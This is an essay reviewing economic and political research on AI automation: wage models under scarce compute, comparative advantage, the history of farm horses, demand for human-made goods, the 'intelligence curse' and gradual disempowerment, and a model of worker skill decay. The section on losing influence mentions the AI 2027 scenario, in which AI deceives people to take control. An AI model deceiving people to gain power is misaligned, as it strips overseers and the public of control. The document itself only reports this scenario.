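If compute is scarce, AI can be capable of doing a job long before it is cheap enough to use. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, then more demanding ones. Each time, the affected workers' wages dip while they gradually shift to their remaining tasks, then recover. Total wages rise throughout. By the time firms automate a worker's most demanding task, she already earns no more than the compute would cost, so she faces no sudden change.

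If algorithms are the bottleneck and compute is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and employment in that task drops at once. Workers who can move to other tasks may see their pay rise or fall. Workers whose last task has just been automated always see their pay fall, because until then they had been scarce in work that firms wanted to automate but couldn't. The food growers in the made-up economy lost 90 percent of their wages this way. If computers had been able to do both jobs from the start and compute had accumulated only slowly, the wage would have stayed at 0.5 throughout.

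Restrepo thinks the real path could combine the two, and Thompson and colleagues agree, because compute needs vary so much between fields. They cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that human labour would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A radiographer might therefore have years of warning while a translator had none. Restrepo wants policy to help workers share these risks, since in the jagged case people with similar jobs could do very differently for a while, depending only on whose work AI could do first.

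### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

Korinek and Suh divide work into elementary tasks, much smaller than those in a job description, such as recognising an expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. The outcome then depends on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks humans can do.

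The brain is a finite physical object, which suggests a limit to how hard a task people can do. But as Korinek wrote in an IMF magazine in December 2023, the idea that there is no limit fits economic experience since the Industrial Revolution. People have so far always had harder work to move to. Over that period, though, machines could do only a small part of what people do, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when they can do nearly all of it.

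If there is a limit, machines reach it and wages collapse to the cost of having a machine do the same work, much as in Restrepo's model. If there is no limit, wages may rise forever, as long as the share of tasks only humans can do doesn't shrink faster than the economy accumulates capital. Each new machine makes the remaining human work more valuable, but displaced workers also crowd into that work and push pay down. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. The threshold is this high only because the simulated economy can expand its capital by 18 percent a year, far faster than real economies do.

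They simulated four cases.

| Case | Tasks only humans can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Most go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

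In both AGI cases, wages collapse before machines can do everything. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages start to fall sharply when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and end up about 85 percent lower. Pay could therefore collapse even in a country with plenty of work that only humans can do, because too many people would be competing for it.

The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's basic model is consistent with Restrepo's proof. After full automation, the wage equals that in an economy with no automation, so workers lose only what they had gained from earlier automation. That loss can still be large. The simulations' starting values imply that the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, or by 64 percent. A fall of that size would reduce a salary of $60,000 a year to about $21,000, which is enough to live on in most places, and a salary of $2,000 to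 about $700, which is too little in many places. The starting values are illustrative, so these figures show only that the model allows wages to fall below subsistence for some people.

When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model, wages eventually fall even if human tasks have no upper limit. In a version of the business-as-usual scenario where mineral owners receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 a worker earns no more than a machine. With the same interest and depreciation rates as before, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.50. If AI speeds up invention, however, wages can rise again after a collapse even while the labour share keeps falling. Korinek and Suh did not combine scarce minerals and faster invention in one model, so they can't say which effect would be stronger.

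They also considered a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the 20-year case, it would start doing so in year 14, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. At that point a small tax on the fully automated economy could pay workers more than the protected jobs do, as long as the government could make the owners of the machines pay it.

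## Whether comparative advantage or demand for human-made goods keeps labour valuable

In Restrepo's model, as in Korinek and Suh's, a worker who competes with machines ends up earning no more than it costs to replace her with one. There are two main arguments against concluding that her work becomes worthless. One is that even a machine that is better at everything can't do everything at once, so it is still worth leaving some work to people. The other is that people may want some things because a human made or performed them.

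### A worker who is worse at everything

Suppose a robot can write 100 pages of software or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or cook 5 meals. The robot is a hundred times better at software but only twice as good at cooking. If the person spends an hour cooking five meals, the robot saves half an hour, in which it can write 50 more pages. An owner who is short of robots would therefore pay the person up to the value of 50 pages for that hour, although she could write only one page in it. She has what economists call a comparative advantage in cooking, because she gives up less software for each meal than the robot does.

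Her wage depends on robots being scarce. If anyone can rent another robot for $2 an hour, it can cook the five meals she makes in an hour for $1, so nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and a job, but she earns only $8 in an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to live on if her food and room cost $20 a day.

As in Restrepo's model, the danger comes from necessities that stay expensive while other things get cheaper. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, expects land and energy to become the scarce ones. He starts from a standard formula for output:

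Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

A is the level of technology, L the number of workers, human and artificial, and K the amount of capital. If land is fixed, a and b add up to less than 1, and each worker adds less to output as the numbers of workers and machines grow. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, for example, a thousand times as many workers and machines would halve wages, but technology would only have to double to offset this.

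Barnett accepts that innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI. He thinks it must eventually run out, because productivity growth of even 1 percent a year would multiply output about 10¹²⁹-fold over 30,000 years, and the observable universe has far fewer atoms than that. Once innovation runs out, wages would fall to the cost of maintaining the cheapest worker, human or AI. If an AI needs less energy than a human body, that wage wouldn't buy enough food for a person.

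Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. A limit thousands of years away would not explain either date, unless AI sped up invention enough to bring the limit much closer. The earlier date depends more on the possibility that firms can copy AI workers faster than they can build railways and factories for them to use. This could happen, but Barnett points out that AI workers would also help build the railways.

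Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks that scarce resources matter less at present because they receive only a small share of income. In a post on wages under full automation, he argues that if a robot could do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that electricity would be worth a lot, and power companies would charge accordingly. He is responding to the common worry that no one would hire a person if a robot could do the job so cheaply. Without crowding, cheap robots need not reduce anyone's pay.

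He also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Firms can use capital as tools for workers or in production that needs no workers. As production without workers becomes more profitable, firms move capital into it and workers have fewer tools. If capital receives a third of the income from production that uses workers, his formula implies that wages halve when production without workers becomes four times as productive and fall by 90 percent when it becomes a hundred times as productive. Innovations that made each worker ten times as effective would cancel the 90 percent fall.

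Trammell also disputes Korinek and Suh's estimate of where wages would end up. They fit their model to today's economy and then change it so that machines are perfect substitutes for people. He shows that an equally reasonable way of making that change gives a very different final wage.

### What happened to horses

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief compared people with the horses that tractors had replaced on farms. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production in the same way. A year earlier, he had explained that past experience might mislead because machines had so far replaced muscle, but computers were taking over mental work too (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

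The American horse population grew for most of the machine age, from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) puts the peak on farms at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million were left, and farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors.

These figures exaggerate the parallel in one way, because people don't disappear when nobody hires them. The amount of work the animals did is a better comparison, and it fell even further. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reported that about two-thirds of the farms still working horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

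In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues from comparative advantage and history that human labour will stay valuable. Over the past three centuries, he says, trade and population growth have exposed less able workers to competition from millions of people who are better at every task, and those workers' incomes have risen. But the competitors needed food and homes too, so they couldn't keep working for less than a person needs to live, whereas AI workers might.

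In a second essay, *What About The Horses*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to readers' questions with three main reasons why people differ from horses. Engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI might be a thousand times better than people at programming and only twice as good at economics. People can also use new technology and equipment, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Finally, people own the AIs, so they can spend the proceeds on things that people make.

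The history of the tractor weakens the first reason. Olmstead and Rhode describe early petrol tractors as good for ploughing but useless for weeding between growing crops, a job tractors could not do until the McCormick-Deering Farmall arrived in 1924. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, but by 1960 tractors supplied 97 percent of the pulling power on American farms. Horses kept the work that tractors did badly only until manufacturers built better tractors.

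The second reason holds only as long as someone keeps making equipment for people to use. Farmers stopped investing in such equipment for horses. Csorba counted 3.45 million horse-drawn corn and cotton planters in 1941 and 689,000 in 1956. This is the shift of capital that Trammell describes. A firm that can buy a self-driving tractor has little reason to pay for a cab and a driver, even though people are much more adaptable than horses.

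Readers of Tabarrok's first essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat. One of them, Charles Dillon, added that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, even without competition from AGI. Tabarrok grants that high wages are not certain and calls his case plausible rather than a mathematical deduction. He has shown that people could keep well-paid work alongside better machines, but whether they would depends on how cheap and versatile the machines become.

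His third reason is the strongest, since horses owned nothing and bought nothing. But ownership does not necessarily protect workers. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because people also have other sources of income. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells automation. A person with no investments would need either state support or customers who still want something from a human. Demand for horses eventually came from recreation, which accounted for nearly all of the 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999.

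### How a mild taste for human work could be enough

A human-intrinsic good, such as a live concert, is valuable partly because a person made or performed it. No machine can supply one, however capable it is. Restrepo assumes that with enough compute machines can make up for a missing human touch. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* (2026), Trammell shows how much can change if they can't. He supposes that people's satisfaction, or utility, is

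u(K, L) = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can give this person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so she could live very happily without any human work. Yet if L stays at 1 while K grows, she ends up spending nearly all her money on human-made goods.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of one, in human-made goods | Labour share |
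|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

In a competitive market, prices reflect how much people want one more unit of a good. Someone with ten units of machine-made goods hardly wants an eleventh. When K doubles from 5 to 10, the price of each unit falls about 150-fold, so total spending on machine-made goods falls about 75-fold. The number of people who can sing doesn't grow, and an extra song is still worth as much as before. At K = 10, human-made goods take 99 percent of spending but provide only about 6 percent of satisfaction.

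Most economic models cannot produce this outcome because they treat everything as a single "output". In such models, labour keeps a high share of income only if people remain necessary for making both machines and the things people enjoy. In Trammell's example, robots can build robots without human help, and labour is scarce only for work that people want a human to do.

The market for human-made goods and services would have to grow enormously to keep labour valuable. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of the American economy, and wages in them less than 0.6 percent. Small sectors can grow large, but this one starts at about the same size as mining, which makes up 1.2 percent.

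### Why labour's share could fall anyway

Trammell himself expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. His example assumes that everything except human work becomes plentiful, but natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and patented goods could all stay scarce. Their owners would then compete with singers for people's money.

Some machine-made goods could also stay valuable however many there are, because buyers want to have more of them than their rivals. If every country doubles its army, none is safer, and each still values a further 1 percent increase as much as before. There are then twice as many weapons, each worth half as much, so military spending keeps its share of income. The share could rise if the largest army almost always wins. Trammell thinks the share spent on lawsuits might fall instead, because beyond some point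 extra legal work may no longer change the verdict.

Other wants may have no limit. Someone who has all the cars she wants may still want more years of life, however many she gets. Trammell also gives the example of a philanthropist who thinks that happy artificial minds are good and uses machines to create as many as possible, so she always wants more machines. If people like her accumulate enough wealth, their purchases could make up nearly all of the economy, even if everyone else spends heavily on human performances such as concerts.

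Time may be the most serious obstacle for human-made goods, because people have to give up something else to enjoy them. Suppose L is now the fraction of her time that someone spends on human-made entertainment, N is the quality of the machine-made kind, and

u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L

If N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) is more than 1, every hour with a human performer makes the customer worse off, so she wouldn't go to the concert even if it were free. Many people already prefer driverless taxis, and Trammell expects rich passengers to refuse a free ride with a human driver. If this applied to all human work, wages could fall to zero. But not all human work takes up the customer's time. A litigant who wants a human judge, for example, may spend no longer in court than she would with a machine. The argument is strongest for entertainment, which provides most examples of human-intrinsic goods.

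Machines can also invent new goods that people want. Earlier inventions, such as cars and smartphones, gave people new things to spend money on. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing them, could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all further income on songs. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because rival firms kept developing new drinks instead of making more of the same one.

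Trammell cites economy-wide evidence from a 2023 study by Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. That should raise labour's share of income as the country gets richer, but the share fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital. This is better evidence than the soda example, though it comes from a time when few people paid extra specifically for human work.

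### The labour inside everything people buy

Albrecht, the chief economist of the International Center for Law and Economics, asks what it would take for demand for human work to reach zero. He traces each purchase back along its supply chain, as Leontief did. Buying a cup of coffee pays for some of the labour of the barista, the roaster, the farmer and the truck builder. For human workers to be replaced as horses were, no spending could pay for human work at any stage.

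Albrecht thinks this is very unlikely, because money saved on one thing goes to another. Suppose AI leaves no human labour at all in 85 percent of what people buy. If the other 15 percent goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and people receive at least 30 percent of that money, labour's share is at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it assumes that the 15 percent survives, which Trammell doubts. If new machine-made goods reduced it to 1.5 percent, the same calculation would give 0.45 percent. As Albrecht notes, total wages could still rise. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, total wages would be higher than now once the economy had grown more than 13-fold, which takes almost 90 years at 3 percent growth a year and about ten at 30 percent. Whether wages fell in the meantime would depend on how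 quickly the share dropped.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a race much like the one in Korinek and Suh's model. If the range of tasks that need people halves every decade, the remaining work has to double in value every decade to keep labour income steady. Total labour income is also a poor guide to typical pay, since, as Trammell points out, a few star entertainers could earn most of it.

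Albrecht offers evidence that people move towards human work as they get richer. Most American consumer spending went on goods in 1929, but about two-thirds now goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of the value. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If lower prices had driven most of these shifts, cheap AI would pull spending away from human work.

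But for most of this time, buying a haircut or nursing care meant buying human labour, because no machine could provide either. Someone who spent more on nursing may have wanted a person at her bedside or only to get well. Spending data from before capable robots existed can't show which motive drove the spending.

Albrecht also describes experiments that address the question more directly. When buyers learned that others could not get the same artwork, its value to them rose by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. He infers that people see AI art as easy to copy. This is good evidence that the maker matters in art, where buyers have always cared who made the work, but weaker evidence about services such as plumbing.

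### Which disagreements are about facts

Part of the dispute is about the past, and better data could settle it. Tabarrok argues that workers have received 50 to 60 percent of income for at least 200 years, and that the apparent fall since the 1990s comes from miscounting benefits such as health insurance. Hubmer treats the fall in the American labour share as real. If Tabarrok is right, two centuries of automation have not reduced labour's share, and Trammell loses some of his best historical evidence.

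Other disagreements concern facts nobody can observe yet. Tabarrok and Barnett disagree mostly about how cheap and versatile AI workers will become and how long innovation can offset the scarcity of land and energy. Early evidence on these questions would include robots that do skilled manual work for less than a labourer's food and rent cost, or data centres outbidding farmers for land across whole regions.

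Trammell and Albrecht accept many of the same facts about past spending, but they disagree mainly about what people will want when a machine can do equally good work. Chess is an early test, because computers play far better than any human and people still spend more in total on watching humans play. Trammell acknowledges this and says that some human performances may never lose their appeal, but he doubts that they can hold a fixed share of the economy as new alternatives keep appearing.

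Demand also depends more on the tastes of people with more money, so labour's share of income could fall even if most people prefer human singers, provided that the richest would rather own more machines. Laws could override tastes. If every court had to have a human judge, judges would keep their jobs even if most litigants preferred software.

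## Whether people without economic value would keep political power

If wages collapse, most people's living standards will depend on politics. Restrepo's universal income and Korinek and Suh's tax on a fully automated economy both need a government that is willing and able to tax the owners of the machines. Some writers think governments look after people today partly because they need them, and so doubt that governments would stay willing to tax the owners.

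### What states and firms need people for

A state needs people to do its work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more inclusive government. A ruler who needs skilled workers builds schools, and one who needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need people to staff the secret police, and their soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

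Firms have similar reasons to treat people well. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that offer their programmers high salaries, free meals and a laundry service because a programmer can leave for a competitor.

The financial incentive to educate people could disappear if AI reduced how much education adds to their earnings. Suppose a country spends $100,000 on educating a child, who then earns an extra $500,000 over a lifetime and pays 30 percent of it in tax. The treasury gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the extra earnings to $50,000, the treasury gets back only $15,000. The government might still pay for the school because voters want it or because ministers care about children, but people disagree about whether such reasons are strong enough without the financial return.

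Earlier machines only partly reduced this dependence. A tank still needed a crew, and a factory still needed workers whom the state could tax. AI might replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers within the same few decades.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that relies on oil income gains little by educating its people. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies that rely on income from AI will likewise lose their incentive to invest in people.

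They expect the change to begin with hiring. In their scenario, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year. Most firms first stop recruiting juniors, then use a recession or a bad quarter as an opportunity for layoffs. As AI improves, it also replaces managers until only the top executives remain, and a few boards replace those executives with AI too.

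Meanwhile, it becomes easier to turn money into results. Today an investor with a billion dollars still has to find talented people and persuade them to work for her. If she can run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI instead, people who start with talent but no capital lose their main route to wealth and power. Eventually states get most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and have little financial reason to fund schools or welfare.

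Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If rich countries' revenues came to look like Saudi Arabia's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. The test is useful because the shift could show up in government accounts before anyone lost any rights.

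This argument also bears on whether demand for human work could keep people employed. Most parents may want a human teacher for their children, but the state pays for many schools and might stop. The argument applies less to concerts and other things people buy for themselves, although customers would still need an income.

Drago and Laine propose to "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting catastrophes means building defences against AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, so that governments have less reason to put all powerful AI under central control. Diffusing AI means building tools that make people more productive, and later giving each person an AI agent that works and earns money for them. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets, so that people keep ownership. To strengthen democracy, they want campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures. They also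 want governments to prepare ways of sharing AI's profits, such as a public wealth fund.

They admit that tools can't keep people economically useful forever, because competition would make firms drop human workers once AI worked better without them. In the long run, their plan therefore depends on widespread ownership and strong democracy, although they say that institutions alone won't be stable under the curse. The plan could work if people secured ownership and better institutions while they still had bargaining power.

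### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In a broader argument about what they call gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues say that people influence society both deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and simply by taking part in it. An economy made up of human workers and customers has to serve people reasonably well, even if nobody plans it that way. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

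Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and most of them can spend because they earn wages. If those wages disappear and nothing replaces them, firms will produce for other buyers, such as companies building data centres. A manager who wants people to check every decision may lose business to a rival who lets AI decide.

Culture has also depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems created and passed on much of the culture themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the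 same personality after a few lines of prompting.

The state could come to rely on AI for revenue, policing and drafting laws. Politicians might still hold office and citizens might still vote, but both would depend on AI to explain what the laws meant.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can use their profits to influence the state and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. This could make it hard to use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state redistribute income. Redistribution also creates a new problem. If everyone lives on government payments funded by taxes from AI, people depend on a government that no longer needs them. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a universal income, even a generous one.

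In *AI 2027*, people lose control because the AI deceives them. In this scenario, they could lose it even if no AI wants power and every AI does exactly what its user asks. The loss could come from choices that may each be reasonable, such as a firm cutting its costs, a ministry buying faster software, or a lonely person choosing an AI companion that is always patient.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people are richer than today but have little say in anything important, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and people can no longer meet their basic needs. They think the severe outcome could plausibly end in extinction. The mild outcome follows more directly from their argument, because the severe one also requires governments to let people go without food or shelter in a very rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate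 how likely that is.

### What oil states show

Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is a weak example, because minerals still in the ground earn a government nothing and the country has suffered long wars. Causation may also run the other way, since a war that drives out other businesses leaves a country dependent on its mines. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports that the economists Brunnschweiler and Bulte found evidence that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence on resources.

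Drago and Laine quote a more informative comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with public services.

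A government that lives on oil may still have reasons to look after its people. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would not need to fear a revolt. They may be right, but their prediction is about weapons and policing, so the history of oil states can't confirm it.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo argued that earlier studies had overlooked lasting differences between countries, such as their history and culture. They accounted for these differences statistically, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to hold democracy back.

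Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of producers. The difference is fivefold if only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person, rather than $100, count as producers.

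Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts, and could use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. Haber and Menaldo had also pointed out that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross show that countries without oil democratised more. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) writes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, but he is a leading advocate of this view.

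The finding since 1980 supports the idea that governments answer less to people whose taxes they don't need. It is weaker evidence that existing democracies would collapse, because it concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies. It also raises a problem for redistribution. Today the profits from AI go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did. Taxing these profits heavily would pay for a universal income, but it would also give governments the independent revenue that seems to have protected dictators. Leaving the money with the companies would be little safer if they become as powerful as states.

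The most hopeful case is Norway. van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana prospered while other resource-rich countries did badly. Drago and Laine cite the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption when it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which is encouraging for today's democracies because most countries in it became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

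Norway, however, has always depended on its people's work. Only about 30 percent of state revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still staff the economy and the army. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per person, which would yield about $12,000 a year at a 4 percent return, far less than a typical Norwegian wage. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall, but no country has yet tested whether democracy survives when the state doesn't need its citizens.

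### Votes, property and loyal AI

People don't need a job to vote. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet political parties compete for their support and governments pay them large sums. This is good evidence that voting can protect people who produce little. But pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to retire one day, so pensioners have economically useful allies. A whole population without work would have no such allies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that elections could continue while AI advisers made most of the real decisions.

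The two accounts disagree about whether owning shares in AI companies would protect people. Drago and Laine expect those who are rich when AI replaces labour to stay on top permanently, because their money can buy superhuman work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't guarantee power when the economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In either case, people who own nothing would lack even this protection.

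Another hope is that AI which faithfully serves its users could defend their interests. An agent could read every proposed law, warn its user about the ones that would harm her and help her organise with others. Both works include something like this among their remedies. But a company's AI would lobby just as faithfully for the company, and could run on far more compute. Drago and Laine also doubt that AI will transform how people coordinate before it replaces their work.

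### How society might react

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says he thinks Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, treat people as onlookers and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised before when technology threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

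Jedlička expects something similar on a larger scale. People whose living depends on the AI industry could form one political bloc, and people who have lost their work or independence another. The outcome would also vary between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear would be "global and permanent".

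He calls the most dramatic possibility a social singularity, the point at which people's expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society so much that AI development changes course, perhaps before such AI exists. If warnings of disempowerment caused a backlash that stopped AI development, predicting disempowerment would have prevented it.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist and how, but he overstates when he says they ignore feedback that could slow the process. In their original paper, they ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and answer that growing corporate wealth would weaken the response. They also propose taxes on AI income and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect such limits to be mostly temporary because a country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits could fall behind others.

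Jedlička's historical examples also show how much timing matters. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. People would therefore have the most power to resist while the economy still depended on them. He thinks a revolt could also come suddenly after years of apparent calm, but by then the army might no longer need soldiers who could change sides. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

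*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI, called a token tax, and recommends passing it before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax, so passing it early would help only if people kept enough influence to defend it.

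## Models of lost skill, lost knowledge and unrecognised expertise

Most of the economic and political arguments so far concern AI that does its work well. The lost-skill future would require AI that is good enough for people to stop practising but still sometimes fails. Workers could then lose skills, communities could let their shared general knowledge decline, and buyers could lose the ability to tell expert work from imitation.

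Lost skill, lost knowledge and unrecognised expertise can each happen without the others. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may get worse at it even though the manuals are complete and everyone knows who is qualified. Programmers may stay skilled but stop publishing their solutions, which leaves newcomers with less to learn from. A country may have good doctors and good textbooks while its patients can't tell a doctor's advice from a bad chatbot's.

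### Why a firm may let skill decay

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a job better than the worker when it functions, but sometimes fails and leaves her to do the job alone. While the AI is functioning, the firm chooses the worker's level of involvement, h, which runs from 0 if she leaves everything to the AI to 1 if she takes a full part.

Let s be the share of a standard workload that she could complete correctly on her own, a the share that the AI completes when it functions, and p the probability that it fails. In each period her skill changes by the difference between two terms:

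Learning = φ × h × p × (1 − p) × (a − s)

Erosion = γ × (1 − h) × (1 − p) × (a − s)

The constants φ and γ set how fast people learn and forget. The worker loses skill when the AI functions and she isn't involved. For a given level of involvement, she learns fastest when the AI fails half the time, because Singh and colleagues assume she needs both good AI output to learn from and failures to practise on.

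The learning and erosion terms both grow with the gap between the worker and the AI. That is reasonable for learning but odd for erosion, because it implies the weakest workers forget fastest and anyone as good as the AI forgets nothing. An experienced surgeon who stops operating probably has more skill to lose than a beginner.

Her skill stays constant when h = γ/(φp + γ), where h is her involvement and p is the AI's failure rate. In one numerical example, φ is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. If the AI fails 45 percent of the time, she keeps her skill with an involvement of 0.57. If it fails 5 percent of the time, she needs 0.92, so she would have to take part in nearly all the work. The more reliable a system is, the less prepared its operators are when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

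Involving the worker reduces output today, because she is worse at the job than the AI. The firm gets something back later, when the AI fails and a more skilled worker can do more. But a more skilled worker also costs more, since other employers would pay for her skill. In the example, the firm stops involving any worker who is worse than the AI once

p₂ ≤ δ / [β × (φp₁ + γ)] = 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.525) ≈ 0.10

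Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of failure today (0.45) and in the next period, δ measures how strongly her involvement affects output, and β is the weight the firm puts on the future. So a firm that expects its AI to fail a tenth of the time lets everyone's skill decay, even though it knows it will have nobody to do the work when the AI fails.

Even when the firm maintains skill, it may not aim very high. If p₂ is 0.35, it aims for a worker who can do about 25 percent of the workload alone, half as much as today's AI can. It fully involves workers whose skill is below about 22 percent and lets the skill of anyone above about 29 percent decline.

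The firm's decision makes sense given what it knows and the costs it bears. But a failure costs the firm only the lost revenue, and in a hospital the patient may lose much more than the hospital. Singh and colleagues also assume that the firm knows how often its AI will fail. A firm that expected a 10 percent failure rate and got 35 percent would have wanted to keep skills that it had let decay.

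Workers may object before that happens, because their skills affect what they can earn elsewhere. If they choose employers partly by what they will learn, firms have a new reason to involve them. Singh and colleagues find that this can shift a firm's attention from its least skilled workers to those who are nearly as good as the AI, since they gain most from extra skill and cost least to involve, but this would do little for newcomers. When workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, mobility makes firms invest less in skill, because a rival may hire the people they trained.

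Some employers already set rules to keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that staff must handle alone before getting access to AI, and a requirement at Shell that early-career employees frame a problem before using AI on it. Such rules cost less than rebuilding a lost skill, but a firm that reasons like the one in the model would adopt them only while it expected enough failures to justify the cost.

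### How shared knowledge could run down

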